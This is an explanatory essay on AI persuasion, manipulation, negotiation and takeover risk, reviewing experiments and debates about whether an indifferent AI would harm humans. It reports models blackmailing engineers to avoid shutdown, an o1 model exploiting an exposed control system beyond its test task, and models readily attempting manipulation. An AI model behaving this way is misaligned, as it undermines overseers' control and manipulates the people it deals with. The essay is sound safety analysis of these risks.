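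In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The model was instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged about nine minutes. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

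Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with an extra 1.6 points of agreement. Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but post-trained differently, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, getting the same improvement from size alone would take about 160 times as much computing power. Among models that AI companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect.

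Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the AI wrote at least twelve possible replies and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

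General capability only partly predicts how persuasive a model is. A fairly weak model with the right training can persuade as well as a much stronger one, so an AI's overall advantage over people may be a poor guide to how well it could manipulate them.

Knowing details about the individual has also added surprisingly little so far. Giving the AI details such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion made it 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and never more than 1 point. Most of the persuasive effect seems to come from a general idea of what convinces people, at least for political opinions. Personal details would presumably matter more for getting a particular engineer to hand over a password.

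### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the same research group, compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. They used text conversations and the same 0 to 100 scale. Their control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
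|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI still beat them, and no individual in any of the groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

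Much of the AI's lead came from speed. It typically wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at a debater's length and pace, it only tied with the coached debaters. Speed helps by letting a persuader fit more into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the slowed version. Across the groups, people and AIs that made more claims also changed more minds.

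Accuracy mattered much less. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. Giving reasons starts to turn into manipulation here, because someone who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them, and may conclude that the argument has some merit because it contains so many.

An AI doesn't seem to need to lie to persuade people. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. However, methods that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate as a side effect. When GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, for example, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

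An AI that could get what it wants by making true statements would avoid some of the risk of being found out. But this would work only if the facts supported what it wanted people to do. There may be no honest argument that would convince an engineer to disable a misaligned AI's off switch.

### Beliefs, actions and time

An AI that wants the engineer to do something may need to do more than change her opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But they found no sign that the AI had larger effects on behaviour where it had larger effects on attitudes. A test of how well an AI changes political opinions may therefore poorly predict whether it could get somebody to flip a switch.

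In one test in the comparison with human experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking with a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, while talking with the AI increased it by about 21p.

These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. An AI that needed the engineer's loyalty for years would therefore have to keep talking to her, though one conversation might be enough if it needed only a single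 signature.

The AI would also have to get the person to listen. The participants had volunteered for a paid study, and the political conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend discussing housing policy with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might also learn to dismiss arguments they know come from AI. So far there is little evidence of this, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive.

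### Does trying harder to manipulate work better?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. One group talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Another group talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A third group read one-sided information cards.

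In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had no such instructions. But the extra manipulation didn't change more minds or produce more signatures or donations. In the investment experiment, it made people more confident in a choice they already favoured but didn't lead more of them to switch. It did lead more people to switch in the health experiment, where the model was otherwise least effective.

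Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to adopt it where it attacked outsiders or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their results don't show whether more capable models are better at manipulation. They do show that counting manipulative replies doesn't reliably measure an AI's influence, since an AI could fail despite using crude pressure or succeed with hardly any.

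### Does capability predict the attempt?

An AI that could manipulate people might never do it, so some tests measure whether a model tries. Kowal, Timm and Godbout (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, asked models to attempt harmful persuasion, such as convincing someone to join a violent extremist cause. Many were often willing to try, even on subjects where they would always refuse to give direct help. This shows that they will manipulate people when a user asks, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so for their own purposes.

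In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study published in June 2025, Anthropic placed AI models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues recall in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

Strictly speaking, blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, but it has similar requirements. The AI needs to know something damaging about the engineer and be able to contact him, and he must have some say over whether to shut it down. An AI that nobody could shut down would have no reason to blackmail anyone to prevent a shutdown.

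Claude Opus 4 was more prone to this kind of misbehaviour than Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable Anthropic model from the same generation. But newer and more capable Claude models do much better because Anthropic changed how it trains them, so the results don't show a simple relationship between capability and misbehaviour.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training mostly hadn't rewarded blackmail by accident. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it hadn't covered situations in which the model acts on its own. The model apparently treated the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test where it could sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

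They then tried several ways to correct this in Sonnet 4, and averaged the results over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

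A good score on the blackmail test doesn't reliably show that a model will behave well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Newer models may also score well because they have read about the original test. To rule this out, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training came before the study was published.

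These experiments suggest that capability affects what an AI could achieve by manipulating people, but whether it tries depends more on its training and instructions. The hypothesis that manipulation peaks at intermediate capability advantages assumes an AI that will manipulate people whenever doing so serves its goals, so it doesn't apply to an AI that has learned not to manipulate them.

### When a stronger model bargains with a weaker one

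In the table at the start, buying cooperation always cost 6. But a more capable AI might negotiate a lower price, which would give it less reason to manipulate people. If it could bargain the price down to 1, it would prefer paying people to manipulating them even at the medium advantage, where manipulation cost 2. Experiments in which AI models bargain with each other give some idea of how much a capability gap affects the terms.

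In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller was given the wholesale cost, and the buyer was given a budget and told to get the lowest price it could. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the stronger bargainers. When it bought from a weaker model, the seller got 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 got when it sold the same goods to a copy of itself. When a weaker model bought from DeepSeek-R1, it paid only 1% to 2% extra. In a separate test of six models of different sizes from Alibaba's Qwen family, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

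Weaker models also made mistakes that no competent shopper would make. One of the smaller Qwen models went over its budget in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. When some buyers revealed that they had a large budget, the seller asked for more than the retail price, and the buyers paid it. This is close to manipulation, since the seller profited from the buyer's poor judgement rather than from offering something better.

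The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where AI agents bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. The company ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

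People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice they were getting worse deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. If people can't tell they are getting a bad deal, a stronger AI can bargain hard without much risk of putting them off.

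The more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, though. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) studied 9,840 supply contract negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. Among models from the same company, the more capable one tended to get a larger share of the gains. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gains, while a buyer using the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Capability was a poor predictor across companies. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller against the other companies' best models, keeping only 27% of the gains.

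Capability had a clearer effect on whether a model avoided unprofitable contracts. The weakest models accepted contracts that would lose money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects any such contract. This would stop the worst deals without requiring the weaker side to be as clever as its opponent, though it wouldn't get that side a good deal.

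An AI can understand what its target wants and still be bad at using that knowledge to its advantage. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) tested models in negotiations over several issues at once. The models could usually say what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use this to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another. Training models on whole negotiations instead of single replies, as the paper suggests, might fix this weakness.

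All of these tests put AIs against each other, so they don't measure how a person would do against a much more capable AI. They do suggest that a person who bargains through an agent as good as the other side's may not be at much of a disadvantage, as long as the agent is really working for them.

### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Small groups with a moderate advantage have sometimes gotten other people to do much of their fighting. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the Spanish conquests in the Americas as precedents for an AI takeover. Kokotajlo warns that he isn't a historian and that a few case studies don't prove anything about AI.

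Hernán Cortés had to fight his way out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with heavy losses. He took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and helped start a wider uprising against them. By the final assault in May 1521, according to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. After the victory, the Spanish broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

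Cortés had the means and a reason to manipulate the peoples who resented the Aztecs. He learned who they were and could talk to them through interpreters, and he needed their help because his 1,000 soldiers could not have taken Tenochtitlan alone. Once the Spanish were strong enough to rule without their allies' consent, they had less reason to keep their promises. This fits the idea that a stronger side depends most on winning people over when its advantage is moderate.

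But much of what Cortés did was ordinary alliance-building. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs and may have thought they were using him. A broken treaty also doesn't prove that he meant to deceive them from the start. This may have been a commitment problem, in which the Spanish meant to keep their word but broke it once they were strong enough.

Francisco Pizarro relied more on force. He arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, soon after a civil war, and captured the emperor Atahualpa at a supposedly peaceful meeting. Atahualpa's subjects paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spanish killed him anyway. Seizing one man gave Pizarro influence over millions because the empire was used to obeying its ruler. An AI that could control or impersonate a few senior officials might gain similar influence.

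Smallpox is the most obvious problem with the comparison. It killed huge numbers of people in Mexico, including many of the Aztecs' leaders, and it probably helped cause the Inca civil war by killing the previous emperor. Without it, Cortés and Pizarro might well have lost. Disease doesn't explain how the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, Kokotajlo's third example, captured ports around the Indian Ocean, but capturing ports is much easier than conquering an empire.

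It is also unclear how much the conquests had to do with capability. The Spanish had steel swords, horses, guns and ships, which count as power rather than capability. If Cortés had swapped positions with the Aztec emperor, he might have done no better than the emperor. But some of the Spaniards' advantage was knowledge. They knew from earlier conquests in the Caribbean how to set local rulers against each other, while the Aztecs had never met Europeans. An AI that had studied every recorded war and negotiation could have a similar advantage over people who had never dealt with anything like it.

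In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that he had read more history and hadn't changed his mind. He was arguing against an overly simple view of military takeovers, and Cortés's conquest does show that counting each side's own soldiers isn't enough to predict the winner. But Kokotajlo chose conquests that succeeded. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men and many of the same advantages. He found no ally like Tlaxcala there, and only four of his men reached Mexico.

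## Harm from an agent that wants nothing from humans

Cortés needed soldiers from Tlaxcala, and an AI that manipulates a power station engineer needs her to keep the electricity on. An AI that had no use for people and didn't see them as a threat would have no reason to pay, threaten or trick anyone. It could still harm people, because whatever it built would use land, energy and materials that people depend on.

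### When disregard is harmless

Suppose a river carries 100 units of water a day past a town that needs 20. An AI upstream uses the river to cool its computers and gives the town's interests no weight. If it takes 30 units, nobody in the town notices. If it takes 90, the town gets half of what it needs, even though the AI's attitude to the town is the same.

Disregard is lethal when humans and a stronger AI depend on the same resource and the AI leaves too little of it. For example, an AI that cools its computers with a town's drinking water could deprive the town by using the water up or by returning it too hot or dirty to drink. If it used seawater instead, it could expand a great deal without affecting the town's supply, although it might eventually want the town's land.

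A growing capability advantage can make harmless disregard lethal. For most of history, nothing people did could reach the snails and other molluscs that live only around hot springs on the deep seabed. Companies now hope to mine copper, cobalt and zinc there, though they have no wish to harm the molluscs. Marine Technology News's *Deep Sea Mollusks Threatened by Mining Efforts* reports that 125 of 201 such species are at risk of extinction, because mining would stir up sediment and smother everything nearby. The danger is still mostly in the future, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN, 2026) attributes it to the potential impacts of mining.

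### Sunlight and $77

People who expect a superhuman AI to leave Earth alone often point out that the solar system is enormous. Earth does receive very little of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, while the light at its distance d from the Sun is spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The fraction it intercepts is therefore

R² / 4d² ≈ 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

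Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the whole Sun. Leaving a hole so that Earth kept its sunlight would reduce the AI's energy by only a tiny fraction. He compares this to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, giving away about $77, which is the same fraction of a fortune Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion. Arnault won't give you $77 just because he is rich enough not to miss it.

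An AI with no regard for anything on Earth would choose an energy income of 1 over an income of 0.999999999546, because it would take the larger income however small the difference. The size of the solar system alone is therefore not a good reason to expect an AI to spare Earth.

The comparison with Arnault doesn't show that an AI would have no regard for people. Arnault has reportedly given around $100 million to charity, so a prediction that he would spend a little of his fortune on others would have been right. Yudkowsky accepts that rich agents spend money on things they care about. But he points out that if Arnault spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of a far larger number of possible things. An AI would likewise be unlikely to leave Earth its sunlight by chance.

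The comparison with Arnault is also slightly unfair, because he has a good reason to refuse any one stranger $77. Giving that much to everyone alive would cost more than $600 billion. An AI would have only one Earth to spare sunlight for, though it might have other claims to consider, such as those of earlier AI models that wanted planets of their own.

If an AI did want people to live, it could sustain them with only part of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. Growing their food takes much more, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them, but plenty of sunlight would still be left over.

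### Harvesting both the Sun and the forests

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an indifferent AI would take the energy in Earth's plants and animals even if the Sun has vastly more, because it could take both. Burning a forest would benefit the AI whenever the forest held more energy than the AI used to collect it. If the AI left the forest alone but took all the sunlight, the forest would freeze, and so would people. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect" if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends.

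Soares guesses, from an old calculation, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. If so, burning all life on Earth would provide a one-time supply of energy equal to about ten days of Earth's sunlight. An AI with a complete Dyson sphere would collect that much in less than a thousandth of a second, but the energy would be far more useful to an AI just getting started on Earth. Soares suggests that even a small head start could let its probes reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands.

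His argument is weaker while the AI is short of equipment. If it has a hundred robots that can either cut down trees or build solar panels, it gets fewer panels for every robot it sends to the forest. It would leave the trees standing until it had robots to spare. That could save the forest permanently if the AI's project were small, but only temporarily if it kept building robots.

People might not survive until an AI built a Dyson sphere. In a reply to Soares, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more plausible danger than the sphere, though he guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI by only about a month.

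### Brennan-Marquez's case for coexistence

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks even a powerful misaligned AI would probably not wipe people out or subjugate them. He argues that agents with conflicting goals, including different species and rival groups of people, usually end up in one of three kinds of non-catastrophic relationship.

The first is mutualism, in which both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The wolves seem to catch more rodents near the monkeys, and the monkeys may get some protection from other predators. The two sides needn't be evenly matched, as people and bees show. Brennan-Marquez imagines learned bees in 10,000 BC warning that humans might one day destroy them. The bees would have been right about the risk but would have underestimated how useful pollination would make them. An AI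 might similarly employ people to hunt for rare orchids, or keep them in case they became useful later.

He also considers avoidance and indifference. People mostly swim away from jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and rival gangs and companies usually find it easier to look for new markets than to fight to the death. A group under attack tends to fight back harder as it becomes more desperate, so the attacker can lose more by finishing it off than by starting the fight. Indifference is the most common relationship, since people have no conscious dealings with most species, including most plankton.

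Mutualism and avoidance can both be worse for humans than they sound. Brennan-Marquez counts domestication as mutualism and suggests that Bengal cats have benefited from it. People who lived like pet cats would be safe and fed, but the AI would be coercing them, as a zoo coerces a tiger. He also accepts that avoidance can be violent, as when people kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes without endangering mosquitoes as a whole.

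Brennan-Marquez then argues that a bigger capability advantage wouldn't make catastrophe more likely.

1. An AI that gets better at eliminating people also gets better at avoiding them and at cooperating with them.
2. It will choose whichever option serves its goals at the lowest cost, and greater capability lowers the cost of all of them.
3. So greater capability alone gives us no reason to expect elimination to become more common.
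4. Without such a reason, we should expect an AI's relations with humans to resemble past relations between species and groups, which have mostly not been catastrophic.

People with a technology that could instantly kill whole schools of jellyfish might still not use it that way if it also let a diver deal with just the one jellyfish in front of her. Jellyfish might also learn to keep away from people.

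### Where avoidance doesn't help

The second step is convincing when the weaker side is only a nuisance. Suppose avoiding jellyfish takes people 1 unit of resources a year and exterminating them would take 100. If technology cuts both to a tenth, extermination still takes as much as a century of avoidance, so people who plan only ten years ahead have no more reason to exterminate jellyfish than before. An agent that planned a thousand years ahead might choose extermination, but it might have done so before the technology improved too.

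Competition for resources is different because becoming more capable can make it worthwhile for an AI to take them. Suppose an AI could get 5 units of value from some forest land, but clearing it would use up 20, so it leaves the forest alone. If it becomes more capable and can clear the land using only 2, clearing it brings a net gain of 3. The AI may also have become much better at building around forests, but it still has to clear them to use the land underneath.

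Brennan-Marquez replies that a more capable AI might find a better source of whatever it wanted, or share the existing one to avoid a long fight. A better source would protect the forest if the AI then had enough, or if working the new source kept all its machines busy. Otherwise Soares's point applies, and the AI uses both. Sharing to avoid a fight makes sense only if the weaker side can fight back, and trees can't.

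### What people have done to other species

Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that human indifference has destroyed many rainforest plants and animals. The IUCN's Red List, the standard scientific catalogue of extinction risk, gives some idea of how often this happens. Species listed as "threatened" face a high risk of extinction in the wild.

| Species counted | What has happened to them | Share |
|---|---|---|
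| All assessed species, October 2025 | Extinct | 0.5% |
| All assessed species, July 2026 | Threatened | 28% |
| Freshwater mussels and snails | Threatened | 44% |
| Birds | Populations falling | 61% |
| Molluscs found only at deep-sea vents | Threatened by possible mining | 62% |

The first figure, 935 extinctions among 172,620 species, comes from Artensterben's *Slender-billed curlew* (2025). By July 2026 the Red List covered 175,909 species (Artensterben, 2026), more than 49,500 of them threatened (GDA, *Actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500 las especies*, 2026). The figure for mussels and snails is from December, when Tierwelt's *Rote Liste* (2026) covered their first global assessment. The IUCN found that the share of bird species in decline rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. According to The Wildlife Society, the main cause is habitat loss from deforestation, farming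 and logging.

Much of this harm is incidental, like the harm people do to other species without intending it. Southern Africa's desert rain frog, for example, became a threatened species because of diamond mining and plans for new energy infrastructure along the coast where it lives, according to IUCN Amphibians.

But the Red List also includes animals that people hunted or tried to get rid of, so it doesn't measure incidental harm alone. The assessed species aren't a random sample of life on Earth, and a threatened species may recover. Nitnaware (2026), in *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*, reports that the number of sei whales has roughly tripled since the 1970s thanks to international protection. That recovery is partly due to people who cared about whales, so the figures may understate the harm that an agent with no regard for others would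 do.

### Can we count species to get a base rate?

A base rate is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. From the Red List's extinctions, we could estimate the chance that humans will wipe out a Bee or a Jellyfish at about 1 in 185. From its list of threatened species, we could estimate the chance that either will get into serious trouble at more than 1 in 4. The relevant figure for humans and AI depends on which cases are similar to theirs.

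Most of Brennan-Marquez's peaceful cases involve species that barely compete with people, such as plankton, which can live alongside shipping lanes. Humans have more in common with chimpanzees, which can't live in a palm oil plantation. Humans are large, breed slowly and need a lot of farmland, and an AI that developed in human cities would start out using the same power stations and land.

Counting species also exaggerates how much evidence there is. If a logging company clears one valley and leaves another, and each contains a thousand species of beetle, the count shows a thousand disasters and a thousand cases of peaceful coexistence, but the company made only two decisions. If it left the second valley because it couldn't get its machines up the road, all thousand species might be in danger as soon as it bought better machines.

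The third step of Brennan-Marquez's argument has a more general problem. For nearly all of human history, people lacked the means to drain a large wetland or dig up the seabed, and many peaceful relationships with other species lasted for that reason. Human capability is still growing, and the Red List figures cover only one point in that growth, so we can't use them to determine how things will end.

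An AI's expansion could also be catastrophic for humans without causing their extinction. Rollo's *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat* cites data showing that humans and their livestock make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth. Most wild mammal species still exist, so a count of species would miss most of the decline in wild mammals' share. Similarly, humanity would still count as a surviving species if an AI's expansion killed nine in ten people.

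The comparison with frogs can also make people's position look worse than it is. People can notice that their water is running out, explain this to an AI, move, or go to court, while a frog can only move. This gives people better chances than frogs if the AI has at least some reason to listen. Brennan-Marquez is right that a stronger agent won't necessarily dominate a weaker one, and that predictions of catastrophe need to explain why an AI would. But his count doesn't give a reliable probability, because it mixes cases where the two sides want the same things with a far larger number where they don't.

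### Goals that run out and goals that don't

An AI's goals largely determine whether it would want the same things as people. An agent can completely achieve a bounded goal with limited resources, but more resources would always help it pursue an open-ended one.

The harm done by an AI that wants nothing from humans depends more on how much material its goal needs, and where that material comes from, than on how harmless the goal sounds. Brennan-Marquez thinks an AI that wanted to make its own kind of art or exhaustively master Go would hardly affect people, while one that wanted to turn Earth into a perfect sphere might destroy civilisation. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so an AI that wanted to examine them all could use every computer it was able to build. Reshaping Earth is a goal the AI would eventually finish, but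 it would be lethal because people live where the work would take place.

Greater capability has opposite effects on AIs with limited and unlimited goals. Suppose an AI wants exactly 100 paintings a year and needs an acre of land to produce each one. If it becomes ten times as productive, it needs only 10 acres and can give back the other 90. Now suppose it wants as many paintings as possible, and taking over another acre means giving up the equivalent of five paintings. Expanding isn't worthwhile when an acre produces one painting, but it is when an acre produces ten. Barnett's suggestion that very capable AIs would have little to gain by harming people fits the first AI much better than the second.

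Yudkowsky and Soares expect a real AI to be more like the second. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they point out that people want only so much oxygen but can nearly always think of a use for more money, so someone who wants both is never completely satisfied. Likewise, one open-ended preference is enough to give an AI a use for more resources, even if all its others are bounded. If an AI had 100 unrelated preferences and each had a 1% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

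An agent's goodwill toward a weaker species may do little to protect that species. Many people care about chimpanzees and work to protect them, and hardly anyone wants them gone, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want timber and land. People already have plenty of land, but they can take the chimpanzees' land without giving up any of their own.

Open-ended preferences don't always lead to expansion, because more resources may not be worth the effort. Gallow, for example, doesn't find becoming a billionaire worth the effort. Greater capability could remove that limit by making the effort trivial. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who say they have no grand ambitions whether they would wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it for them. Someone who would say yes has a large ambition that doesn't show in everyday life,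 because they have no such easy way to achieve it.

An agent with a bounded goal can also use a lot of resources if it wants to be certain of achieving it, like the AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could build defences against anyone who might repaint it blue. Suppose an AI removes nine tenths of its remaining doubt each time it increases its use of resources tenfold. It could raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, then to 99.99%, but never reach 100%. An AI that was content with 99.9% would stop there, so the resources an agent uses depend on its rule for stopping as well as its goal.

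Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers could make such a rule last. An AI that was happy with any plan that got the job done might build a successor without that limit, just as a lazy person might build a hard-working servant. They predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a superficial habit, which would disappear once the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because persistent ones make more money. The commercial argument is stronger than the prediction about training, because that prediction concerns systems far beyond any that researchers have tested.

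However, an agent can be persistent without having an open-ended goal. In 2024, OpenAI tested its o1 model on a security exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the network, found a control system that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. The model went well outside the intended task, but retrieving that one piece of text was enough to complete it.

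An AI that needed only a few solar systems' worth of material could still kill humans, because it would start on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares think the simplest way for it to reach material beyond Earth would be to use up Earth's resources first. It could still fully achieve its goal by starting with a small factory and mining asteroids, but if that took even slightly longer, an AI with no regard for people would need some other reason to accept the delay.

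## How much regard for humans would lead an AI to spare them

Even a little regard for people might lead an AI to accept a short delay for their sake. Researchers disagree widely about how much regard an AI would need to spare people. Some think an AI willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on people might save them. Mohseni calculates that an extremely capable AI might have to care about almost nothing except human wellbeing. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers count as sparing people and how they measure regard.

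### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano set out the more hopeful view in an online exchange with Soares. He measured an agent's "kindness" by the share of its resources it would spend helping weak agents get what they want. He argued that humanity spends much more than a millionth of its resources this way. A millionth of the world's annual output is a little over $100 million, and one American animal charity, the ASPCA, raises more than that in a year.

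Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to Christiano to be about 90% confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources. He thought this confidence was unwarranted. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they spend over a million times as much.

He wasn't claiming that AIs would make real sacrifices for people. Humans kill cows because they want beef, but they wouldn't kill one for an arbitrarily small benefit. An AI that was kind in this limited way would spare people only if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

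People may expect an AI to share a trait only because they happen to have it themselves. A species that loved ice cream, for example, might expect every intelligent being to love it. Christiano accepted this point about tastes such as art. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so people aren't asking about kindness only because they happen to be kind.

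Yudkowsky traces human kindness to about ten accidents of history, such as early humans' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano draws the opposite lesson. If ten separate things each made people a little kinder, other kinds of mind probably have their own lists, and many small causes tend to average out, as the rolls of ten dice do. Today's AI models learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and developers reward the models for at least appearing kind.

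The counterargument he found most convincing was that evolution shaped human motives mostly before humans were clever, and might have removed their kindness if it had kept shaping them afterwards. Developers do keep training an AI as it becomes clever, but this would remove kindness only if kindness lowered the AI's score in training. An AI that spent years on tasks where considering bystanders was a handicap might well stop considering them.

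A single example of a kind species is not enough to show that AIs will probably be kind, but it does make it hard to defend near-certainty that they won't be. Christiano himself guessed at the time that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

### Soares on what it means to satisfy a preference

Soares accepts that an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on people in exactly the right way would give them a decent chance of an enjoyable future, but he doubts it would find that way. It might grant people's wishes, which only the most careful people might survive. It could go by what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would want after much reflection. It would also have to decide whether a baby should grow up, even though the baby has no view on the matter.

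Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship, because he would value that more. Even if helping the fish takes few resources, an agent may use those resources for something it likes better. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the exchange took place, similarly said that an AI trained on human writing might come to care about an idealised human and find real ones a poor substitute.

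Christiano replied that someone who tried to help a creature and saw that it hated the help would normally try something else. People can avoid killing a cow without working out what it would want after centuries of reflection. Another participant pointed out that an agent worried about helping badly could leave the weaker creature alone, which would be toleration.

Soares had in mind a subtler failure, in which an AI offers people a series of changes and they agree to each one, but end up as something they would never have agreed to become at the start. The exchange changed his view slightly, and he came to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that a misaligned AI would keep people around and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them.

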